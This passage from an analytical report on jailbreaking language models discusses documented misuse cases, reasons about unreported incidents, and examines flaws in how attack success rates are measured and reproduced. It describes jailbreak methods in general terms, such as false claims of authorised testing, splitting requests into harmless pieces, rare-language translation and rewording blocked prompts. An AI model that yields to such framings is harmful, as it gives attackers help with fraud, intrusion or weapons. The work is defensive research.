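This leads to an objection to marginal risk. If the baseline is always whatever is already available, it can excuse every step of a gradual rise. Suppose the free tools got from 2 victims to 10 in eight small steps, each adding one victim per 1,000 letters. The maker of each tool could truthfully say that it added very little to what fraudsters already had. If $P_t$ is the number of victims with the best free tool after step $t$, the small steps add up to the whole rise:

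$$\sum_{t=1}^{8}(P_t - P_{t-1}) = P_8 - P_0 = 10 - 2 = 8$$

A rule that permits any increase of one victim or less would have let every one of these tools through.

The problem can also arise without any change over time. Suppose two companies sell assistants that write the same fraudulent letters in response to the same trick. Each company can point to the other's product to argue that jailbreaking its own gives an attacker nothing new. Both must block the trick to stop a fraudster from getting the letters, but under this calculation neither has a reason to go first.

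*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds very little risk if it only repeats what people can already do easily. But it warns that a comparison on the day of release doesn't show how much harm will follow. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, an open model whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if jailbreaks still work on it. The framework therefore recommends deciding in advance when to repeat the comparison. This would catch a model that becomes more dangerous after its release, but it would miss a gradual rise in risk if each new comparison also used a new baseline.

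One answer is to keep a second baseline at a fixed date. The fraudster's jailbreak has a gain of zero over October's tools and a gain of 8 over January's. A company with a limited number of engineers should use the October figure to decide which jailbreak to fix, so that they don't spend their time on letters anyone can get for free. A bank deciding whether to delay large transfers by its older customers needs the rise since January, regardless of which tool wrote the letters.

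## Demonstrated misuse and what its absence shows

Trials like the one with 153 novices estimate what an attacker could gain from a language model. Researchers learn what attackers have actually done from traces such as prompts posted online, services advertised to criminals, accounts that a developer has closed, and occasional confessions. These traces show that misuse happens, but they reveal much less about how often it happens or whether a jailbreak made any difference.

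### Prompts to share and services to buy

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. It classed 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly because the people who posted them had labelled them that way. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared only one and 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days.

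Five of these prompts had success rates of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. On the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts had success rates below 10%. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%.

People can share a jailbreak without harming anyone with it. Shen and colleagues tested six models on 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's rules prohibited, and the models were most likely to comply with requests for political lobbying, legal opinions and pornography. Many of the people who used these jailbreaks probably wanted nothing dangerous.

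In *Malla* (2024), Lin and colleagues report finding 212 services that plainly catered to criminals, writing malicious code, phishing emails and scam web pages for paying customers. Some sellers misused a commercial model such as OpenAI's, which they had to jailbreak. Others built their service on an open model that had no refusal training and so needed no jailbreak. Either way, the seller had dealt with refusals in advance, so the customer didn't need to know anything about jailbreaks.

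This trade has continued. AI-Radar's *State-Sponsored Hackers Enhance Cyberattacks with AI*, a summary of a report by Google's threat researchers, describes Xanthorox, a product advertised as a custom AI for writing malware. Google found that it ran on several commercial AI products. Google's researchers also saw steady demand on criminal forums for stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid model at the owner's expense. The security company Check Point Research described criminals' adoption of AI in early 2026 as "widespread but uneven". This evidence is about supply and doesn't show how many buyers got anything they could use.

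### What developers have reported

In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for espionage. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the model did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions.

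The group did use a jailbreak, but a simple one. It told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company running defensive tests, and it split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Researchers have studied both tricks, but Anthropic did not trace them to any paper, and an attacker could easily think of them without reading one. Claude's results sometimes included passwords that didn't work or public information presented as secret, so the attackers had to check them. Outsiders could verify little of this account because Anthropic published no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own networks.

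Attackers told similar false stories in other cases that year. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organisations while presenting the work as authorised security testing. In November Google described a hacker it linked to China who got help from Gemini by claiming to be in a hacking competition. By contrast, Google had reported in January 2025 that attackers were pasting publicly available jailbreaks into Gemini with small changes, and that these attempts failed.

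Some attackers got what they wanted without a jailbreak. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its models had refused openly malicious requests from Russian-speaking criminals, who then asked for pieces of code with ordinary uses and assembled them into malware themselves. OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. It judged that attackers were mostly adding AI to their old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

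A campaign from early 2026 fits that judgement. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon attributes the break-ins to management pages that the owners had left open to the internet and to weak passwords without multi-factor authentication. The attacker exploited no flaw in the firewalls' software. Even if the attacker jailbroke a model, stronger passwords would have protected the victims more reliably than better refusals by the model.

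Reports like these are useful, but they can't be added up into a rate of misuse. Each developer can see only its own service, so OpenAI and Google can't see what a criminal does with an open model on his own computer. Developers also choose which cases to publish, and may leave one out because it is embarrassing, the police are still investigating, or describing it would help the next attacker.

Their choices also reflect what matters to them. In February 2026 Google reported attempts to copy Gemini's abilities, many of them by researchers and private companies. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make the model reveal its full reasoning. Such copying is a serious matter for Google's business but puts hardly anyone else in danger.

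### Boko Haram

Two more alarming cases appear in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which says that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram is reportedly training members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks.

The Boko Haram claim comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, a study by Antonia Juelich that Cambridge University published in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes the study in detail. Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the group's two factions. They said that foreign jihadists had trained selected commanders to use chatbots and get around the chatbots' restrictions, and that both factions had set up specialist AI units. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to pass their questions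 up to these units. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, Chow (2026) reports that one commander remembered a session in 2023 or 2024 where outside trainers coached dozens of members around a big screen.

According to the interviewees, the group used jailbreaks. Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* reports that the broad method was to present dangerous requests as legitimate projects. Members also switched accounts when a company blocked one, and asked their trainers for help when a model refused. They learned all this from other jihadists, and nothing in the reporting connects it with published research.

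Some of the help terrorist groups sought from chatbots needed no jailbreak. The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle*, which carries a New York Times report, describes how a trench stopped an attack by fighters on motorcycles. They asked a chatbot how to jump it, a question a stunt rider could also have asked. They then modified the motorcycles and practised over pits of broken glass and fire, sometimes with fatal results, and eventually made a successful attack. Other interviewees said chatbots had told them how to build bombs and which chemicals would make an explosion bigger, which is the kind of help safeguards are meant to block.

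This evidence comes mainly from the memories of people who have left the group. They may exaggerate, and a fighter who credits a chatbot with a bigger explosion may be wrong about the cause. Juelich did not measure how much AI helped or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Google said its experts had reviewed the work and found the answers too vague to result in misuse. Google has an interest in that conclusion, but it is also one of the few parties able to judge what its model would have answered.

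Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told the reporters of Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* that the interviews agreed with what his own research had begun to find. In both, AI makes existing groups more effective without giving them new kinds of weapon. This gives the general picture some independent support, though it can't confirm the account of any particular bomb.

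More press coverage adds very little evidence, because nearly all of it comes from the same interviews. OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is based on news coverage. According to its AI-generated summary, the misuse "directly improved" the group's capabilities, which is more than Juelich established. Treating the study, the newspapers and the database as separate confirmations would mean counting the same 27 people several times.

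Even the dates of the interviews are uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) puts them in 2025 and 2026. The earlier dates may be those of the events rather than the interviews. According to the New York Times, most of the methods date from before the end of 2024. Juelich didn't test them on current products, so the study is weak evidence about whether they would still work.

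### One Russian speaker

The claim about Russian cybercriminals probably refers to a single man. Two reports by the security company TrendAI, *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* and *Six Minutes to Compromise*, describe a Russian-speaking person known as bandcampro. The headline of Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) calls him Russian, but the article describes him only as Russian-speaking.

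He posed as an American veteran on a Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers, which he used to promote cryptocurrency fraud. Gemini wrote his posts, guessed passwords and ran a small network of hijacked computers, including eight in a dental clinic. He got past its safeguards by claiming to be an authorised security tester. The software kept this claim in memory, so he didn't have to repeat it. TrendAI thinks writing in Russian also helped. It mentions no published research behind the method.

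This case is better documented than Boko Haram's, because bandcampro accidentally left his files exposed and TrendAI read more than 200 of his session logs. The account still depends on one company, which sells protection against such attacks. TrendAI's dates are also hard to reconcile, since it says it discovered the files in May 2026 but first told its subscribers about the research in February.

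Bandcampro achieved rather little. He cracked 29 administrator passwords and emptied at least one person's cryptocurrency wallets, but his token scheme collapsed before it earned much. The second report shows that Gemini refused to build a self-spreading program, so the first report is wrong to describe its guardrails as completely off. When he couldn't get round a refusal, he gave up and asked for something else. A stronger safeguard might therefore have prevented more of his work, but he was already running a chatbot on another service, Venice.ai, and might have just moved there.

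### "No incident, so no threat"

Before these cases became public, people could reasonably ask why there were so few. In July 2025 Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, knew of one case in which an attacker had discussed his plan with a chatbot. That attacker took a crossbow to Windsor Castle in 2021. The journalist Joshua Nair reports that Hall warned against legislating too early and admitted that the absence of AI-enabled attacks "could suggest the whole issue is overblown". If Juelich's interviewees are right, Boko Haram had by then been using chatbots for about two years, though no one published the evidence for another year.

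A case can go unreported for many reasons. Before the public hears of it, somebody has to notice the harm, find out that a language model was involved, work out that the attacker used a jailbreak, and publish the result. If each of these happens half the time, only about 6% of cases become public ($0.5^4$). Suppose that $n$ cases occur and that each has a chance $d$ of becoming public. The chance of hearing of none is

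$$P(\text{no reports}) = (1-d)^n.$$

If there were 20 attacks, each with a 5% chance of being detected, the chance of hearing about none of them would be $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so hearing nothing would not be unusual. The table shows how much this chance depends on the detection rate. Its last column gives the smallest number of attacks for which the chance of hearing nothing falls below 5%.

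| Chance that a case becomes public | Chance of hearing of none of 20 | Cases needed to make silence surprising |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 20% | 1% | 14 |
| 50% | About one in a million | 5 |

The absence of public cases is still some evidence that misuse is rare. Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that there have been no cases and that there have been 20, each with a 5% chance of becoming public. If there had been 20, the chance of hearing of none would be about 0.36. After hearing of none, they should therefore lower their probability of 20 cases from 50% to $0.36/(1+0.36)$, or about 26%, which is a good reason to worry less but not to stop worrying.

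The formula assumes that each case is discovered independently, which is often wrong. If one group is behind all 20 attacks and only one researcher could find out, there may be a 5% chance of discovering all of them and a 95% chance of discovering none. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost ten years before people told her about its AI units, and TrendAI's discovery depended on a criminal being careless.

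How much the absence of proven misuse shows depends on the harm. A slightly better scam letter leaves almost no trace of the model that wrote it, so a lack of proven cases is nearly worthless as evidence about fraud. A mass poisoning would be very hard to miss, although investigators might not discover that a chatbot had helped. It is therefore reasonable to infer that jailbreaks haven't caused mass poisonings so far, but not that they haven't caused fraud.

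### "There was an incident, so this attack matters"

Now that there are public cases, researchers can make the opposite mistake of citing them to justify work on attacks they didn't involve. Suppose a researcher develops an automated search for strings of characters that break a model's refusals, and cites GTG-1002 in the introduction to show urgency. GTG-1002 lied about its employer and divided up its work. Bandcampro lied about his job, and Boko Haram reportedly disguised its projects. Nobody in these accounts used anything like GCG. The cases are good reasons to study how a model should respond when users make claims about themselves that it can't check, but they give very little support to work on optimised strings.

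An incident involving a model also doesn't necessarily involve a jailbreak, because leading models often reply to dangerous prompts without one. The counterterrorism organisation Tech Against Terrorism sent thousands of prompts drawn from real terrorism cases to more than two dozen leading models, and the New York Times reports that the models fully refused only 57% of the time. The other 43% of responses may not all have been useful, since a partial refusal can still withhold the important information. The models declined about 80% of the prompts about explosives, but only about a third of those about improvised chemical weapons.

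None of this proves that attackers ignore research. Developers report only the campaigns they detect, so their reports would miss a jailbreak that also evaded monitoring, just as Apruzzese and colleagues' phishing sample would have missed the best fake pages. Attackers also have no reason to learn a harder method while claiming a false job title works. If developers close that route, some attackers may turn to automated searches, as the makers of Flame turned to MD5 collisions. A researcher who expects this should say which safeguard would force the change.

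### Acting before the first case

For some harms, nobody would want to wait for a documented case. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that mass-casualty attacks have been rare more because extremists lacked the ability than because they lacked the motive, and reports warnings that advanced models are beginning to provide it. Some of Juelich's interviewees were open to using mass-casualty weapons, although the group's known use of AI is conventional. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think jailbroken models may already be able to help with chemical or biological weapons, and they want developers to create better ways to report jailbreaks before a crisis.

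A good record so far is not much reassurance about a rare catastrophe. If the chance of one were 10% a year, four years would still pass without one about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). People who favour early action can also point to the size of the loss. If $p$ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, $L$ is the loss it would cause, and a safeguard removes a share $r$ of the risk, then the safeguard is worth its yearly cost $C$ when

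$$p \cdot r \cdot L > C.$$

If a catastrophe that would kill a million people had a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, a safeguard that halved the risk would save 50 lives a year on average. That would justify a lot of engineering and quite a few needless refusals.

But this calculation can justify work on almost any attack anyone can imagine. Whoever invents the attack usually has to invent $p$ as well, and if $L$ is large enough, even a tiny $p$ is enough to justify the work. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* quotes the complaint that claims in this area often come from worst-case speculation "rather than demonstrated use". It predicts that AI will help terrorists gradually, through products everyone uses.

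The years without a catastrophe limit only the combined probability of such invented attacks. Suppose researchers proposed 10,000 different attacks of this kind, each with a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year. Together, their estimates would imply about one catastrophe a year, and the chance of four years without any would be less than 2%. At least some of the estimates would have to be much too high, but the record alone couldn't show which.

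To tell them apart, a researcher needs evidence about each step of the proposed attack. Some people say they would use biological weapons, and expert testers have found a universal jailbreak in every system that UK AISI has tried. It is still unclear whether a model can supply what the attackers lack, because Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was too small to settle the question and newer models may help more. This is enough to justify a filter on dangerous biology and makes a strong case for repeating the trial. A researcher who proposes some other catastrophic attack without evidence for any of its steps has a much weaker claim to the same funding.

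## Reproducibility and the comparison of attacks

Few jailbreak papers include evidence that anyone has misused the attack they describe. Their main evidence is usually an attack success rate, which readers use to judge whether the attack works and whether it beats earlier ones. A second team that runs the same attack may get a very different rate because it allows more tries, uses another judge, or tests a model that has since changed. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that they could not reproduce some published rates while building a benchmark for MLCommons, an industry consortium. They blame differing definitions of success, newer models that resist old attacks, and attacks tuned to one model that don't work on others.

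### Success in any of several tries

A chat model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. Many researchers therefore try each request several times and count it as a success if any try works. With $N$ requests and at most $K$ tries at each, the attack success rate becomes

$$\text{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{1 \le t \le K} J(x_i, y_{i,t}),$$

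where $y_{i,t}$ is the answer to request $x_i$ on try $t$, and the judge $J$ gives 1 or 0 as before. As with UK AISI's 200 tries at each request, a small chance per try soon adds up. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* works this out for an attack that succeeds on 1% of tries. Over 90 tries the chance of at least one success rises to about 60% ($1-0.99^{90}$), and over 400 tries to about 98%. The attack is no better than before, but the attacker has had more chances. (This assumes that every try has the same independent chance, which is only roughly true.)

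Researchers sometimes compare the success rates of attacks that were given very different numbers of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Their main example is a 2023 paper on Generation Exploitation, an attack that varies the settings controlling how random a model's answers are. The paper reported a success rate of 89% for the attack on a version of Llama 2, against 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG collected only one.

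Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment. The chance that any one answer succeeded stayed near 20% under almost all settings. Most of the improvement came from trying many times with settings that made the answers more varied.

They also tried using no jailbreak. They took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks and gave each request, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B 50 times with the randomness turned up. The model gave at least one successful answer to 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% on the same model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, if a complicated jailbreak does no better than asking the same question 50 times, its results give no reason to think the added complexity helps.

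Other researchers count attempts instead of requests. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides confirmed jailbreaks by all attempts, so a request that fails five times and succeeds once adds one success in six, whereas the formula above would count it as a full success. The study's persuasion attack worked on 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5, 3.00% against Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1. These rates can be compared with one another, and they suggest that a later version isn't always harder to persuade. But comparing them with rates from a paper that counts requests would make these models look much safer than they are.

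### Judges that disagree

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, ran eight attacks on three open models, with the same 50 AdvBench requests each time. It scored the results in three ways. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. A trained classifier scores answers for risk. The third judge is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows the StrongREJECT instructions and so also rates how specific and convincing an answer is. The table gives the success rates of four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

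| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a little-used language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the prompt) | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepInception (a nested science-fiction story) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack puts the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and keeps the best answer. It ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read 50 of its answers and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these answers as jailbreaks because they contain no refusal phrase.

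The Qwen3 judge passed more than a third of the DeepInception answers and the classifier passed none, so the Qwen3 judge is not simply stricter than the other two. Nobody can tell which judge was right unless people label those answers independently.

Extra tries also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of useless answers and sees 50 useless answers to each request, it will count about 39.5% of the requests as successes. In a further test, the researchers put the 50 requests to Llama 2 without a jailbreak, 100 times each. The success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 judge, and one researcher who read the answers put it at roughly 42%. Repetition alone probably overcame many refusals, but far fewer than keyword matching suggests.

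The ranking of two attacks also reversed when the number of tries changed. On the model Vicuna, an attack that keeps rewriting the request beat DeepInception 64% to 32% when the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 answers and DeepInception got one. With at most five answers each, DeepInception won 66% to 16%. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

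The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and two date from 2023. The researchers ran the full experiment only once and claim no statistical significance. Nobody had checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels, and the same model had helped build two of the attacks it judged. The percentages are therefore poor evidence about any current product, but better evidence that the scoring can reverse a ranking, since one clear case is enough to show that.

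### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The rates must estimate the same quantity, which means the same sort of request, the same allowance of tries and the same definition of success. Each rate must also be an accurate measurement of that quantity. Their formula for a single try shows how a faulty judge can break the second condition:

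$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose an attack works half the time on each of two models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's answers correctly. On the first model, it recognises 90% of the successes and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% and wrongly counts 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks 14 points safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the judge's errors separately for each model and each attack.

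The requests themselves can also spoil a measurement, because a model that answers them may not have broken any rule. The list of 160 supposedly forbidden requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. It also had ten about political activity. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of these, clearly not break it for two, and be borderline for the other seven.

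### Seventy-two flawed papers and thirty rebuilt attacks

These problems are common in published work. For *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025), 15 researchers examined 72 papers involving language models from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. About half the papers dealt with attacks on models or with their safety, and the rest used models for tasks such as finding bugs. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls, including test data that leaks into training, model-generated labels that nobody has verified, and conclusions about large models drawn from small ones.

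Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found. These figures make the papers look worse than they are, because the count includes pitfalls that the reviewers thought likely but couldn't confirm, some pitfalls are hard to avoid, and a paper with a pitfall may still reach the right conclusion.

The most common pitfall was failing to identify the exact model. It appeared in 53 of the 72 papers (73.6%), and none of them mentioned it. To measure the effect, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key to protect and attacked each version 1,000 times. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% of the time on another with the same name. Open models vary too, because people compress them to run on smaller computers. The attacks succeeded 15% and 58% of the time on two copies of CodeLlama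 that came from different sources but were both compressed to four bits per parameter. The models are old, but when a paper names only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" or "CodeLlama", readers still can't tell which version its results apply to.

Fang and colleagues' *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) seems to point the other way. To rebuild the 30 attacks, Fang and colleagues used one AI agent to turn each paper into a plan, another to write the program and a third to check it line by line. This took 28 minutes per attack on average. They then tested each attack on the model and requests from the original paper, with the original judge where that was feasible. If $\Delta_i$ is the rebuilt attack's success rate minus the published one, in percentage points, then

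$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}\Delta_i = 0.26 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{30}\sum_{i=1}^{30}|\Delta_i| = 5.7.$$

The mean gap of 0.26 points understates how far off the results were, because those that were too high cancel those that were too low. If half the attacks came out 20 points too high and half came out 20 points too low, the mean would be zero. The mean absolute gap of 5.7 points better shows how far off a typical result was, and individual gaps ranged from −16 to +20 points.

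The method was also biased towards higher scores. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short, another agent looked for mistakes and corrected them, but attacks that scored too high were not checked in this way. By Fang and colleagues' figures, the corrections raised six attacks by an average of 8.6 points. This added about 1.7 points to the mean difference across all 30 attacks, which would otherwise have been around −1.5, still a small error. The attack with the largest excess scored higher partly because it handled failed tries better, so it is an improved attack rather than a faithful copy.

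Fang and colleagues got these close matches on the original targets, nearly all of them GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but results on newer models were very different. TAP, an automated search for prompts, had a published success rate of 94% on GPT-4o. The rebuilt version scored 86% on GPT-4o and 0% on GPT-5.1. The average success rate across all 30 attacks was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.13% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

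Some models with low averages still have severe weaknesses. One attack worked on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1, and another worked on 82% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B, a model on which half the attacks never succeeded. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1 several times, so its figures are also for an old model.

Evertz and colleagues and Fang and colleagues can both be right, because a reproducible number can still measure the wrong thing. Fang and colleagues deliberately kept each paper's own definition of success. If somebody rebuilt the translation attack as faithfully and scored it by keyword matching, the result would probably be close to 96% again, and most of the successes might again be requests turned back into English. Rebuilding an attack tests whether the described procedure produces the published number, while most of the pitfalls concern what can be concluded from that number. Fang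 and colleagues also chose only papers with results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, and those papers may be easier to reproduce than the rest of the field.

### Why language models are harder to study than classifiers

Better habits would fix some of this, but part of the difficulty may come from the subject. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn that another decade of research on attacks could bring no meaningful progress. They think language models have made three parts of the work harder.

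The problem is harder to define because "harmful" has no formal definition and, without the old limit on how much an attack could change the input, no rule excludes trivial attacks. A user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it will get harmful output but learn nothing about the model.

Searching automatically for the worst attack is harder with text than with images. Text consists of separate tokens, which can't change by tiny amounts as a pixel can, so gradients are a poor guide to better attacks. Rando and colleagues report that human experts still found stronger attacks than programs did. Without an effective automatic search, a defender has trouble training against the worst attack or finding out how much damage it could do.

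Evaluation is harder because the judge is usually another language model, which an attack may fool along with its target. The judge can also unfairly favour a defence. If a developer filters a chatbot's answers with the same model that a researcher uses as the judge, the filter removes every answer the judge would have marked as harmful. The defence then gets a perfect score, no matter how many harmful answers the model misses.

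Rando and colleagues consider several replies. One is that researchers may be struggling because they have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. A third is that preventing jailbreaks might be simpler than classifying pictures, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to decide when "cat" is the right label. They answer the last point that a user can split a forbidden request into harmless questions. They accept that models have improved against ordinary attacks but see hardly any progress against the worst ones. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, which supports them on this. Their point about human experts is weaker now, since UK AISI's Boundary Point Jailbreaking is automated.

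They want each paper to state whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding. A vague definition of harm is acceptable in work on a real vulnerability if the danger is obvious. Scientific work should study a narrower problem that researchers can define and measure exactly. This distinction also limits where the problems with success rates matter. To show that a product will explain how to make a nerve agent, a researcher needs only one correct answer, and Chouldechova and colleagues agree that such demonstrations are valuable. Researchers need comparable success rates only to claim that one attack is better, or one model safer, than another.

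### Releasing an attack or withholding it

Publishing the prompts and the program is the easiest way to let others check a result, but it also gives them to anyone who wants to misuse them. Maple and colleagues withhold the prompts, templates and code from their benchmark and reserve them for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. They treat each release as irreversible and worry most about attacks on open-weight models, which no developer can repair centrally. They also want to stop developers from training on the test prompts, which would raise a model's score without making it more resistant to other attacks. So far, one MLCommons member organisation has reviewed the code.

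Fang and colleagues tested how much access to the original code affects the success rate of a reproduced attack. They rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once from both the paper and the code. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, while the papers had reported 77.0%. The code added about 5 percentage points for a simple attack and nearly 49 for one of the most complicated.

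Withholding code does little to protect people from a simple attack once the paper has explained it. For a complicated attack, it hinders criminals much more, but equally hinders researchers trying to verify the result. A researcher who rebuilds such an attack from the paper and gets half the published success rate can't tell whether the published rate was exaggerated or he missed a detail. Withholding code also probably protects people less than it used to, since AI agents can now write in half an hour what used to take an engineer much longer. Fang and colleagues published their system while acknowledging that it could help people misuse known jailbreaks.

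The conflict is limited, because many of the errors in this field have nothing to do with secret prompts. A paper can give the number of tries, the definition of success, the exact model version, the test date and the judge's error rate without helping a fraudster. Yet Chouldechova and colleagues often couldn't work out from a paper or its released code how the success rate was calculated. The judge is a partial exception, since Maple and colleagues publish their scoring rules and the judge's error rates but keep its models and instructions secret so that developers can't tune their products to score well on it.

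Researchers could give the dangerous details to an outside reviewer, who reruns the attack and publishes only whether it worked. The reviewer must be competent and independent, and a consortium of large companies can find such a person more easily than a doctoral student can. The extra trouble seems worth it for a universal jailbreak that still works on a widely used model. If nobody runs the model any more, secrecy seems to have little use unless the same method works on newer models.

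### When the target changes or disappears

Even complete records don't help if nobody can run the model any longer. Rando and colleagues complain that companies often patch closed models as soon as they hear of an attack, which protects users but leaves researchers with nothing stable to measure. Open models are more dependable, but only for people who keep their own copies. Maple and colleagues picked ten open-weight models for their benchmark and lost two when the company hosting them changed what it offered.

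*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a typical case in which the success rate of GCG on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, "likely due to safety patches", after the release of JailbreakBench's attack prompts. Anyone who first tested the prompts in June 2024 would have concluded that they hardly worked.

A fix like that doesn't invalidate the original finding. If a prompt got forbidden instructions from a model in March and the developer repaired the model in April, the attack still worked in March, though the prompt can no longer be called dangerous. But somebody who tests the prompt in May can't tell whether the attack was fixed or never worked. The GCG case needs the word "likely" for this reason, since outsiders could see the rate fall but not why.

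Once a flaw has been fixed, the best evidence that the attack worked comes from the developer. Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak, with an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, is more convincing than if another academic had succeeded with the same email. In case the developer stays silent, researchers can ask another team to repeat the attack before they report it, and can keep the system's full answers with its version and the date. A result without any of this evidence deserves less confidence after the fix, because nobody can check it any more.

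How much the fix covers also matters. Shen and colleagues found that a little rewording can revive a jailbreak that a developer has partly blocked. In that case, the original finding is still a useful guide to where to look.

A patched attack is least useful as a benchmark for newer ones. If an attack from last year scored 90% on last year's model and a new one scores 40% on this year's, the new one may well be stronger. Finding out means running both on the same model with the same judge and the same number of tries. A saved copy of an open model makes that possible for years, but the result might not hold for the products people use. Evertz and colleagues found that 34 of the 72 papers they reviewed extended their conclusions to untested models without enough evidence.

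## The Fable 5 jailbreak report and the scoring of severity

In June 2026 a commercial model went offline because of a jailbreak report that hardly anyone had read. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had heavy safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend computer systems. On Friday 12 June, the US government put export controls on both after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

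According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

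### A request to repair some code

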